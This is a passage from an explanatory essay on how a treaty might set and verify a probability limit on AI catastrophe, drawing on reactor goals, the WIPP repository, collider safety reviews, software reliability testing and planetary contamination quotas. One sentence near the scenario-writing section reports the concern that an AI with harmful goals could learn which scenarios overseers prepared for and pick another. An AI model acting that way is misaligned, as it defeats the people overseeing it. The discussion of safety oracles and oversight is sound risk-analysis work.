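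Bates's own best estimate from the same survey was 1.6%. Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for another problem, simulating many possible worlds by drawing a probability for each step from the spread of answers and multiplying those probabilities together. One low value is enough to make the product low, so most of the simulated worlds were fairly safe, and Bates concluded that the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. The 1.6% is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values, so low values influence it heavily. For example, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 25% is also 1.6%.

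The objection to Bates's figure is that humanity gets one draw, as in the game with the urns, and the probability of a single event is the arithmetic mean of its probabilities across the simulated worlds. Simulating the worlds doesn't lower this mean. If the draws for the six steps are independent, the mean of their products equals the product of their means, which is the original 18.7%. Most of the simulated worlds can be safe while the overall chance of catastrophe is almost one in five, because the remaining worlds are dangerous enough to raise the mean that high.

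The geometric mean can still be useful for combining estimates from experts who have judged the same evidence, since logarithmic pooling works in a similar way. But Bates used the spread of answers to represent uncertainty about which world we live in, and that kind of uncertainty should be averaged arithmetically. Even so, Bates's advice that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk still holds. Bates also didn't regard 1.6% as negligible, and compared it to a bone marrow donor facing a 1.6% chance of death to save a stranger.

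Negotiators would have another reason to avoid the geometric mean. Zamalloa-Chion worries that AI laboratories will produce clever arguments for a probability of doom of one in ten billion. If one member of a four-person panel gave that estimate and the other three said 25%, the arithmetic mean would be 18.75%, but the geometric mean would be 0.11%, well under the parties' limit.

### Mean estimates in the American reactor goals

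The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to choose which figure to limit when it wrote safety goals for reactors after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's history of those goals, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), traces the choice to the commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In 1980 the committee proposed limits on the expected values (means) of various risks. It expected large uncertainties and significant differences between independent estimates of the same risk. A mean reflects some of that uncertainty, because a small chance that the risk is very high raises the mean.

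The commission's final policy of August 1986 adopted mean estimates and set two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The commission also proposed, for its staff to examine, that the mean frequency of a large radioactive release should be below one in a million per year of reactor operation.

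The commission used more than the mean to deal with uncertainty. Nobody had much experience of severe accidents, so engineers were unsure how a melting core would behave or how much pressure the containment building would face. In its policy, the commission therefore told staff to quantify the important uncertainties as far as was reasonable and to examine the physical processes behind them. It also told them to support the probabilities with "deterministic" arguments, in which an engineer assumes that an accident happens and shows that the plant can cope. Above all, the commission kept its requirement for defence in depth, or several layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on one estimate being right.

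The policy did not explain how to use any of this to reach a decision. In March 1986 the advisory committee complained that it saw no appropriate guidance for including uncertainties in decisions. It wanted best estimates presented with all their uncertainties, assumptions and omissions, but added that how to use such information in a specific decision "remains to be determined".

Later guidance from the NRC separates three kinds of uncertainty: about the values of a model's inputs, about the model itself, and about whether the model is complete. A mean can easily include the first kind, and it can include the second if someone assigns weights to rival models. But it can't include a type of accident that nobody has thought of. The commission's 1983 version of the goals also excluded two known dangers, sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, because there was no basis for measuring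 those risks. If the parties to an AI limit followed that precedent, they would leave out people deliberately using AI to make weapons, which is one of the two main routes to catastrophe.

The number in a limit also depends on which figure it applies to. When the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, proposed its own goals in 1981, it specified that they were for mean values and said that more conservative estimates would call for higher numbers. The same is true of the invented limit. For a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.1%, the mean reaches 1% when the 95th percentile reaches about 3.4%, so a 1% limit on the mean is as strict as a limit of about 3.4% on the 95th percentile. A state that demanded a limit on the 95th percentile, the more cautious figure, could offer a higher number in exchange, but the two limits might no longer be equally strict if the distribution changed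 shape.

The reactor goals are a weak precedent for a treaty, because reactor operators don't have to meet them to hold a licence. Travers (2001) told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy was "not a regulation", though it influenced regulatory decisions. In 1987 the advisory committee recommended using the goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate, not to judge specific plants, and the commission supported this.

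The commission has avoided setting a binding number. Part 53, its 2026 rule for new reactors, refers to the two health objectives without codifying them and sets no single standard of acceptable safety, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*. *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), a note by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. This can work when a regulator has legal power over the applicant, but a state that proposed its own measure to other states could choose one it was sure to pass.

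### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The standard for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a better precedent because it is binding. WIPP is a repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where the US Department of Energy buries radioactive waste in a layer of salt 2,150 feet underground. The waste consists of contaminated clothing, tools and equipment, mostly from making nuclear weapons. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether the site complies with the standard.

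The EPA's *Containment requirements* (2006) cover the total radioactive material that escapes from a repository in the 10,000 years after disposal. The chance of exceeding the quantity set in the regulation's table must be less than one in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that quantity must be less than one in 1,000. Negotiators could copy this structure for AI by setting a lower probability limit for a larger number of deaths.

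The regulation doesn't demand proof. Over such a long period, it states, proof "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word", so the department has to establish a "reasonable expectation" of compliance. It does this with a computer model, following a procedure in the EPA's *Results of performance assessments* (2006):

1. The department documents a probability distribution for each uncertain input to the model.
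2. A computer draws a value for every input at random from across its whole distribution.
3. For each set of values, the model produces a curve showing the probability of exceeding every possible size of release.
4. The department repeats this until it is at least 95% likely that the highest curve is above the 99th percentile of all the curves the model could produce.
5. It shows the full range of curves, and demonstrates with at least 95% statistical confidence that their mean meets the limits.

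The fourth step determines how many curves the department needs. Each new curve has a 99% chance of falling below the 99th percentile, so n curves all fall below it with probability 0.99ⁿ. For this probability to be at most 5%, n must be at least 299.

A repository can pass even if some of its curves fail. Suppose that 290 of 300 curves give a 1% chance of exceeding the permitted quantity, and the other ten give a 50% chance. The mean is about 2.6%, well under the 10% limit. Because the department must show every curve, a reader can see the ten that fail and ask which inputs produced them.

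The 95% confidence requirement guards only against sampling error. A mean calculated from a few hundred random curves may differ from the mean of all the curves the model could produce, and the department has to show that this difference is too small to matter. A limit on the 95th percentile of the curves would be a different and much stricter requirement. For radiation doses to individuals, the rules require 95% confidence in the median as well as the mean, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

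If the same requirement applied to AI, a government could meet it by running its computer for longer, without anyone learning anything new about AI. For the lognormal panel whose mean is about 0.8% when values above 100% are counted as 100%, 300 random draws would typically put the upper end of the confidence range at about 1.2%, which is above the invented limit. With 2,000 draws, it would be about 0.94%, which is below the limit. The extra draws make the estimate of the mean more precise, but they don't test whether the model or the panel is right.

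The EPA deals with that in other ways. In its 1985 Federal Register announcement of the standard, it described a set of six qualitative requirements as equally important to the rest. It also inspects the evidence behind the inputs, so the department can't improve its result just by choosing convenient data. According to the agency's *WIPP News* page, updated in September 2026, the EPA still rejects data from experiments with plutonium and magnetite, an iron mineral, because they don't match the agreed model of the repository. It also rejected earlier results for plutonium and iron metal because the documentation fell short of its quality standards.

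Congress requires the EPA to recertify the site every five years for as long as it operates, according to the EPA (2022). The agency first certified it in 1998 and has since completed four rounds, which began in 2004, 2009, 2014 and 2019. In its most recent decision, on 3 May 2022, the EPA found that the site still complied and listed analyses the department should improve for the next application.

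Even this schedule has become longer. Since 2023 the department has been able to count the five years from the date the EPA declared the last application complete, instead of from the previous application. The EPA set the next deadline at 26 November 2026, about seven years after the 2019 round began. The agency's reason was to allow more scientific work and more contact with the public. Parties to an AI limit would need to decide in advance which event each deadline is counted from.

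WIPP meets all four checks for a reviewable commitment. Another team can rerun the model, the result can show a breach, the review recurs, and the department can change the outcome by choosing what it buries and where. WIPP shows that a government can be bound by a limit on a probability that nobody will ever observe. But the EPA and the department started with an agreed model of a fixed place, whose geology doesn't change in response to regulation. An AI panel has no such model, so its mean would mostly reflect the weights it gave its members.

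### Letting the highest estimate decide

Because the mean depends on those weights, some parties may prefer the upper probability, which doesn't. Using the upper probability would give the most pessimistic panel member a veto. If new safeguards convinced nine members that the risk was only 0.01%, but the tenth stayed at 25%, the upper probability would still be 25%. The parties' conduct could then lower the figure only by changing that member's mind. Governments would concentrate on who joins the panel, and a state that wanted to stop a rival's AI programme would need to get only one pessimist appointed.

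A limit on the upper probability also tends to forbid everything when people know little, because the upper probability of catastrophe is 100% if the evidence rules out nothing. Laboratories might need to build and test AI systems to get better evidence, but the limit would forbid that too if anyone on the panel thought the tests were dangerous enough.

Even a ban on advanced AI could exceed the limit. Suppose one expert estimated a 2% chance per decade that somebody would break the ban in secret and cause a catastrophe. The ban would fail the 1% test, as would every other policy, so the test couldn't be used to choose among them. A treaty could avoid this by applying the limit only to projects that need permission, so that refusing permission would always comply. But the limit would then no longer cover the total risk, which the parties had promised to control.

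People who favour the upper probability can reply that a limit should be hard to meet when nobody knows whether a technology is safe. An airline can't fly a new aircraft while experts disagree about whether its wings will hold. On this view, which fits Russell's demand that companies prove their systems safe, a high upper probability shows that the companies haven't yet done so, even if it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. They can also argue that it is better to delay the benefits of AI while waiting for better evidence than to risk extinction, which nobody can reverse.

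Zamalloa-Chion gives this some support. He argues that great caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates of catastrophe, and that most industries set their limits so that failures almost never happen. But he opposes regulation that demands "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". A strict limit on the upper probability could encourage companies to produce these, because a company would gain nothing from an honest reduction from 25% to 5% if 5% were still over the limit.

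A credal set is supposed to contain the distributions that the evidence allows, not every opinion that somebody holds. To limit the veto, the panel could require a written argument for each estimate and exclude estimates that conflict with established facts, much as the EPA excludes data. This would help against careless pessimists, but it wouldn't remove the 25% in the running example, which came from specialists who had spent eight weeks defending their reasons to sceptics.

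The parties could instead exclude remote scenarios. Guidance for the American waste standard (copy on CustomsMobile) lets assessments ignore types of event with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years. Geologists can often estimate how rare an earthquake or a volcanic eruption is at a particular site. The panel could exclude a scenario in which AI escapes human control only if its members agreed that it is very improbable, and they disagree about whether it is.

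Switching to the mean would remove the veto only on a panel with at least 27 sceptics for every concerned member. On any panel that represented both groups fairly, the mean and the upper probability would both exceed the invented limit, and only the median could stay under it. The choice between the mean and the upper probability would start to matter if the concerned members lowered their estimates to, for instance, 1.5%. An evenly divided panel would then have a mean of 0.8%, which is under the limit, but its upper probability would still be over.

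## Deriving an upper bound from tests and arguments

The concerned members might lower their estimates if they saw evidence for an upper bound, a figure that the probability of catastrophe probably does not exceed. That evidence could be a record of trials in which nothing went wrong, or an argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

### Records without a failure

Suppose every trial of a system fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so after seeing one you can reject every p that would have given it a chance below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

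(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred trials without a failure give an upper bound of 1%. WIPP's operators must produce at least 299 curves because of the same arithmetic.

The bound's 95% confidence means only that if p were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty sets of 300 trials would produce no failures. The probability that p is below 1% also depends on what people had reason to believe before the trials, so it need not be 95%.

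The table applies the rule to some of the limits already discussed.

| Limit | Clean record that would support it |
|---|---|
| American reactors, core damage: one in 10,000 per year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| Aircraft, failure that kills many people: one in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |
| Invented AI limit: 1% per decade | 3,000 years |
| Russell's AI limit: one in 100 million per year | 300 million years |

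Airlines can pool their records, so ten thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would provide 3 billion hours of data in a century. But there is only one world, so catastrophe-free years accumulate one at a time. By the exact formula, one decade without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability of catastrophe per decade, and three such decades give 63%.

AI developers can run many more trials of smaller events, such as whether a model's safeguards block a request for help with a weapon. A million trials without a failure would give an upper bound of three in a million per request. If people made a billion such requests, up to 3,000 might get through. The bound assumes that the trials resemble real use, but attackers look for the requests most likely to succeed.

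### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft software have long faced this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy of such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait for a first failure to about 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

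Testers can save time if they can run a system much faster than it runs in real life. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives only one input a month, and can process it in a tenth of a second, would need 16 days of testing. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time. An AI catastrophe might involve years of decisions by companies, governments and attackers, and nobody knows how to simulate those decisions both quickly and accurately.

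Testers could also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed its first six bugs. Even if this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why progress slows in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about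 once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and a program that is reliable for one user may not be for another.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the reliability that anyone can demonstrate, but not to levels such as one failure in a billion hours. They don't think such requirements are too strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

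If three separately written programs each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, engineers can multiply the rates to conclude that all three will fail together once in a billion uses. But Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish this independence, because testers would have to look for joint failures that rare. AI developers who combine several safeguards face the same difficulty, since one attack may defeat them all.

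### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors often have reasons to trust a system before they test it, such as a simple design or a good record for similar products. Bayesian inference can combine these reasons with the test results, but it requires a prior, a full distribution over the possible failure probabilities, and few assessors could defend every detail of one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, published in 2011 by Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues, proposes a method in which the assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend. The method then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with that part could give.

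Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a system fails in at most 0.1% of trials, and will say nothing else. Before any tests, the worst compatible prior puts 95% of the weight on exactly 0.1% and the other 5% on certain failure. The probability that the first trial fails is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5.1%

Now suppose the system passes 300 trials. A system that was certain to fail could not have done so, and the worst prior is now a different one. It puts the 5% on a failure probability of about 0.44%, which is high enough to matter but low enough to survive 300 trials fairly often. The worst probability that the next trial fails comes to 0.106%. In general, if the assessor is 1 − x sure that the failure probability is at most y, then after n clean trials the worst case is no higher than

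y + x / ((1 − x) × e × n)

where e is about 2.718.

More trials shrink only the second term, so no amount of testing brings the worst case below y, the 0.1% that the assessor started with. Getting below y requires a stronger claim. For example, an assessor who gave a 50% chance that the system had no faults would get a worst case of about 0.28/n, which approaches zero as n grows. But it is hard to find evidence that software has no faults.

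In the running example, suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the sceptics' 0.1% per decade is not too low. The worst-case probability starts at 5.1% and falls to 1.4% after one decade without a catastrophe and 0.86% after two, which meets the invented limit. This surprisingly favourable result comes mostly from the assessor's initial claim, which the method takes at face value and no concerned specialist would accept. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every decade. AI systems are changing much too fast for that, and a decade without a catastrophe while systems are weak is little evidence about a decade with strong ones.

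### The collider safety reviews

Physicists have tried to bound the probability of a catastrophe by argument instead. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and the Moon and stars have survived them for much longer than any laboratory has operated. Physicists could use that survival to set an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe.

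Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, argued as follows:

1. If such collisions can make dangerous strangelets, cosmic rays have been making them for about ten billion years, and some have ended up in newly formed stars.
2. A strangelet would destroy its star in an explosion that looked like a supernova.
3. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if a new kind had added half as many again.
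4. The probability of making a dangerous strangelet must therefore be below one in 10¹⁹ per collision.
5. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the probability of disaster is below two in a billion per year.

A risk assessment of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) concluded that it could safely run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this doesn't follow from the assessment's upper bound on the risk, which was two in a billion per year. Added up over 500 million years, that bound comes to 100%, so it is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time.

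Kent also stressed that these figures were bounds, not estimates, since the true probability could well be zero. But anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the probability were that high. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the bound was two in 100 million. With 6 billion people alive, that probability would mean 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

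*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a separate review written for Brookhaven by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, based its bounds on the survival of the Moon. The most cautious was one in 100,000 over ten years, or 60,000 expected deaths by Kent's measure. The first version described a weaker bound of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed that phrase and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

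Jaffe and colleagues replied that they had never relied mainly on these bounds. A disaster would require four separate conditions, each of which they considered unlikely on physical grounds. They also showed how each bound could fail. The Moon's survival gives no bound if strangelets form only at rest, in collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. The supernova argument fails if strangelets decay too quickly to reach a star but last long enough to do harm on Earth. They thought such assumptions were bad physics, and that no bound is possible if arbitrarily bad assumptions are allowed. An AI panel would find it harder to judge which assumptions are bad, because it has no established theory to rely on.

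Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help settle the acceptable bound well beforehand. The limit reported for the first atomic bomb tests shows what can happen otherwise. Arthur Compton, a physicist and a leader of the American bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the project's analysis that could have produced this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suspected Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Compton's limit fails the first check for a reviewable commitment because nobody could have reproduced the result.

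### The chance that the argument is wrong

The argument changed again for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where people worried about microscopic black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the 2003 safety study relied on theory that such black holes would evaporate, while the LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) relied on cosmic rays. The 2008 review concluded that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Michelangelo Mangano, whose work with Steven Giddings supported the review, spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

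Such a number assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report claims a one in a million risk, you think there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and you would put the risk at 10% if it did. Then

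P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the claimed figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the result.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. The supernova argument for RHIC has around 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of error, far more than the risk it is meant to rule out.

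In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be left to observe it. After correcting for this effect, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, though their correction depends on further assumptions. The same problem weakens the evidence from years without an AI catastrophe, at least if the catastrophe is extinction.

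One objection is that extra uncertainty could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but a reported risk of one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the true figure to be lower. Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

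If a second, independent argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the risk in the example falls to about one in 100,000. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments for the LHC, each covering cases where the earlier ones might fail. But arguments are rarely fully independent. Kent notes that the RHIC bounds from observation also depended on theory, so an error in the theory could have undermined both the observational and the theoretical arguments.

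For AI, the hardest term to agree on is the risk if the argument is wrong. Sceptics would presumably go back to their 0.1% per decade, and concerned specialists to their 25%. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the second term would be 0.001% for the sceptics and 0.25% for the concerned group. Both are under the invented limit, and the concerned group's figure would stay under it as long as the chance of a flaw was below about 4%. A good enough safety argument could therefore settle whether the limit had been met, even if the two groups still disagreed about everything else. Meeting Russell's limit this way would require the chance of a flaw to be below about one in three million, and no field has shown that its arguments are that reliable. Even for the looser limit, nobody yet has the argument required, which would have to cover every AI system in the world for a decade.

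### Bounds for single AI systems

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a more modest bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Before an AI system acts, a separate program would calculate an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if the bound is too high.

The program assigns a weight to each of many theories of how the world works and updates the weights on the evidence by Bayes' rule. If the true theory starts with weight w, the chance that its weight ever falls below δ × w is at most δ, for any δ between zero and one. In a simplified version of the method, the program therefore takes every theory whose weight is still at least δ × w and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them gives.

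Suppose the true theory started with a weight of at least 1% and δ is 5%, so the program keeps every theory with a weight of at least 0.05%. Three theories remain:

| Weight now | Probability of harm under this theory |
|---|---|
| 97% | 0.01% |
| 2.9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 40% |

The weighted average is about 0.08%, but the bound is 40%, so the program would block the action. As with the upper probability on a treaty panel, the most pessimistic remaining theory is enough to block an action. Here, though, evidence can exclude that theory by pushing its weight below the cut-off.

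The guarantee fails if the true theory is not on the list, or if it started with less weight than the designers assumed. Even when both assumptions hold, there is up to a 5% chance that the program has dropped the true theory, which alone exceeds a 1% limit. Reducing δ makes this less likely, but the program then keeps more of the alarming theories. Real programs could only approximate the weights, and somebody would have to define harm precisely enough for a computer. The bound also applies to one action at a time, so a system that takes millions of actions could comply every time and still build up a large total risk.

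Developers can also make a safety case, a structured argument that a whole system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence, and doubts about the smaller claims add up. If a case depends on ten claims and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the probability that all ten hold could be as low as 50%. If the claims are independent, it is about 60%. To reduce the total doubt to the 4% that the concerned group could accept, the assessor would have to be 99.6% sure of each claim.

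Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to measure such confidence in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), using a safety case that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to justify, but trying to produce them revealed ways to improve the argument. They suggest having several language models act as an expert panel, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. That would help with the first check for a reviewable commitment, but models trained on similar text could all make the same mistake.

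### Catastrophes nobody has listed

Risk modellers start with specific ways AI could cause harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams that link the steps of an attack and give each step a probability that depends on the earlier ones. Its case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. When a new test shows that a model writes more convincing messages, the analyst updates one part of the network, which changes the estimated harm.

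This resembles how engineers have analysed reactors since the 1970s, but they could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can make such a list for general-purpose AI systems that operate in open-ended settings. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls on developers to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but the paper reports that experts have not agreed on what that is, so a reviewer enforcing the code would have no fixed method to apply.

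Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, focus on the missing entries. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Their proposal builds on an American programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and insurers are given the street corner, time of day and wind direction.

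For AI, an agency would write similarly detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate each one's probability and the losses it would cause. The agency would add the results to its total, publish them and write another scenario. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that a scenario doesn't get a high probability just because it is vivid. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) urges the American government to run this exercise for the most severe AI risks.

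The total omits scenarios that nobody has imagined, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, so even if every estimate were exactly right, it would be a lower bound on the whole risk. Suppose the agency has 20 mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a probability of 0.03% per decade. They add up to 0.6%, which leaves 0.4 percentage points of the invented 1% limit for all other scenarios. The exercise doesn't show whether the others total less than that, and scenarios added in the next few rounds might use up the remainder. The underwriters could also be wrong about the scenarios they do have, since there has been no real AI catastrophe to check their figures against.

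Carpenter and colleagues also mention that an AI system with harmful goals, unlike a reactor or a collider, might learn which scenarios its overseers had prepared for and choose something else. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, but an outside reviewer who couldn't see them couldn't reproduce the total.

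## Sharing a limit among countries: the planetary contamination quota

Bounds on separate AI systems or projects must be added up before they can be compared with a worldwide limit. A treaty could fix the sum in advance by treating the limit as a probability budget that the parties divide among themselves. Each country would then answer only for its own share, which would help with the check on conduct because a country has power over its own laboratories.

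### Adding up the shares

The rule that the chance of at least one of two events is at most the sum of their probabilities extends to any number of events, and also to upper probabilities. Each member of the credal set gives the combined event at most the sum of its own probabilities for the separate events, and none of those exceeds the corresponding upper probability. Therefore

upper(A₁ or … or Aₙ) ≤ upper(A₁) + … + upper(Aₙ)

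Suppose ten parties divide the invented limit of 1% per decade equally, and each keeps its upper probability of causing a catastrophe at or below 0.1%. The probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then at most 1%, however their risks are related, so the negotiators don't have to know how they are related. If every party is at exactly 0.1%, the total is 0.996% if the risks are independent and 0.1% if all ten programmes would fail together for the same reason.

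Adding the countries' upper probabilities may make the budget stricter than necessary. Suppose one expert thinks country A's programme has a 0.1% risk and country B's has none, while another thinks the reverse. The two upper probabilities add up to 0.2%, although both experts put the total at 0.1%.

Means can be added in the same way, but percentiles can't. Suppose a panel thinks that each of ten programmes has a 4% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous programme has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, while any other programme has a 0.05% risk. Each programme's 95th percentile is 0.05%, well within its share. But if the programmes are independent, there is a 5.8% chance that at least two are dangerous, and the 95th percentile of the total risk is about 19%. A treaty that limited each party's 95th percentile could therefore let the total far exceed the limit even if every party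 complied.

### Catastrophes that belong to nobody's share

The sum covers only the events on the list. If each event is "this country causes a catastrophe on its own", the list leaves out catastrophes that countries cause by interacting. Two governments might each cut safety testing because they fear that the other will finish first. Thieves might steal a model from a careful country and run it elsewhere without its safeguards. Calling these joint catastrophes J, the bound becomes

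upper(total) ≤ upper(A₁) + … + upper(A₁₀) + upper(J)

If ten shares of 0.1% use up the whole limit, there is no room for J.

The parties could keep a reserve, for example by giving each country 0.08% and leaving 0.2% for J, the probability of a joint catastrophe. But somebody would have to estimate J, and if it turned out to be 2%, the reserve would be exceeded even though no country had exceeded its share. Alternatively, they could count each joint catastrophe in full toward the figure of every country involved. The sum would still be a valid upper bound, because it would include every catastrophe at least once. But a country could then be in breach because of what a rival did, without having changed anything itself. The sum would also have to include countries outside the treaty.

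Dividing the limit doesn't settle the dispute about the total either. If the concerned specialists are right that the total is 25%, at least one country must be over its 0.1% share, or J must be large. Their estimate doesn't show which, so a reviewer couldn't use it to accuse anyone.

### A quota for contaminating planets

Space programmes have already worked under a probability budget. In the 1950s scientists began to worry that microbes on spacecraft would reach Mars, multiply, and make it impossible to find out whether Mars had life of its own. *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) gave the example of a single microbe that reproduced only once a month. If nothing else limited its growth, its descendants could take less than ten years to populate the Martian soil as densely as microbes populate the Earth's.

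The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body founded in 1958, accepted two limits on the risk of contaminating planets in Florence in 1964, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). A spacecraft meant to land on a planet had to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of carrying a single living organism. An unsterilised spacecraft meant to fly past or orbit a planet had to have at most a three in 100,000 chance of hitting it by accident.

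A small study group worked out the landing figure. According to Sagan and colleagues, each member present gave a best estimate for every quantity in the calculation, and the group discussed the results until it settled on a value. The only Soviet member was ill and did not attend. Sagan, also a member, had built the calculation with Sidney Coleman. They started from the goal of a 99.9% chance of completing a large number of biological experiments on Mars before anyone contaminated it.

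In 1969 COSPAR set a limit of one in 1,000 on the total probability that a planet would be contaminated during the "period of biological exploration", which was to end in 1988. Each nation received a fraction of this total and divided it among its own missions (Tennen, 2002, *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*).

In the United States, a quarantine officer at the space agency NASA allocated parts of the limit to individual missions. *Planetary Quarantine*, by NASA's Hall, lists some of these allocations. Mariner 4, which flew past Mars, had 4.5 in 100,000. The two Viking missions, which were to put landers on the surface, had one in 10,000 each, so together they took up a fifth of the worldwide limit.

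These allocations depended on forecasts of the number of missions. A 1967 study forecast 64 flights towards Mars by 2000. Dividing the quota equally among them would have allowed each flight a one in 64,000 chance of contamination, and a forecast of twice as many flights would have halved that. Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981), in *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*, counted this dependence among the system's inherent weaknesses. An AI budget based on planned projects would have the same weakness, and would also reward countries for exaggerating their plans.

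### Why the probability of growth governed the result

To show that a mission was within its allocation, engineers multiplied a series of factors:

P(contamination) = N × R × S × I × L × G

- N is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation.
- R is the fraction that remains after sterilisation.
- S is the probability that an organism survives the flight.
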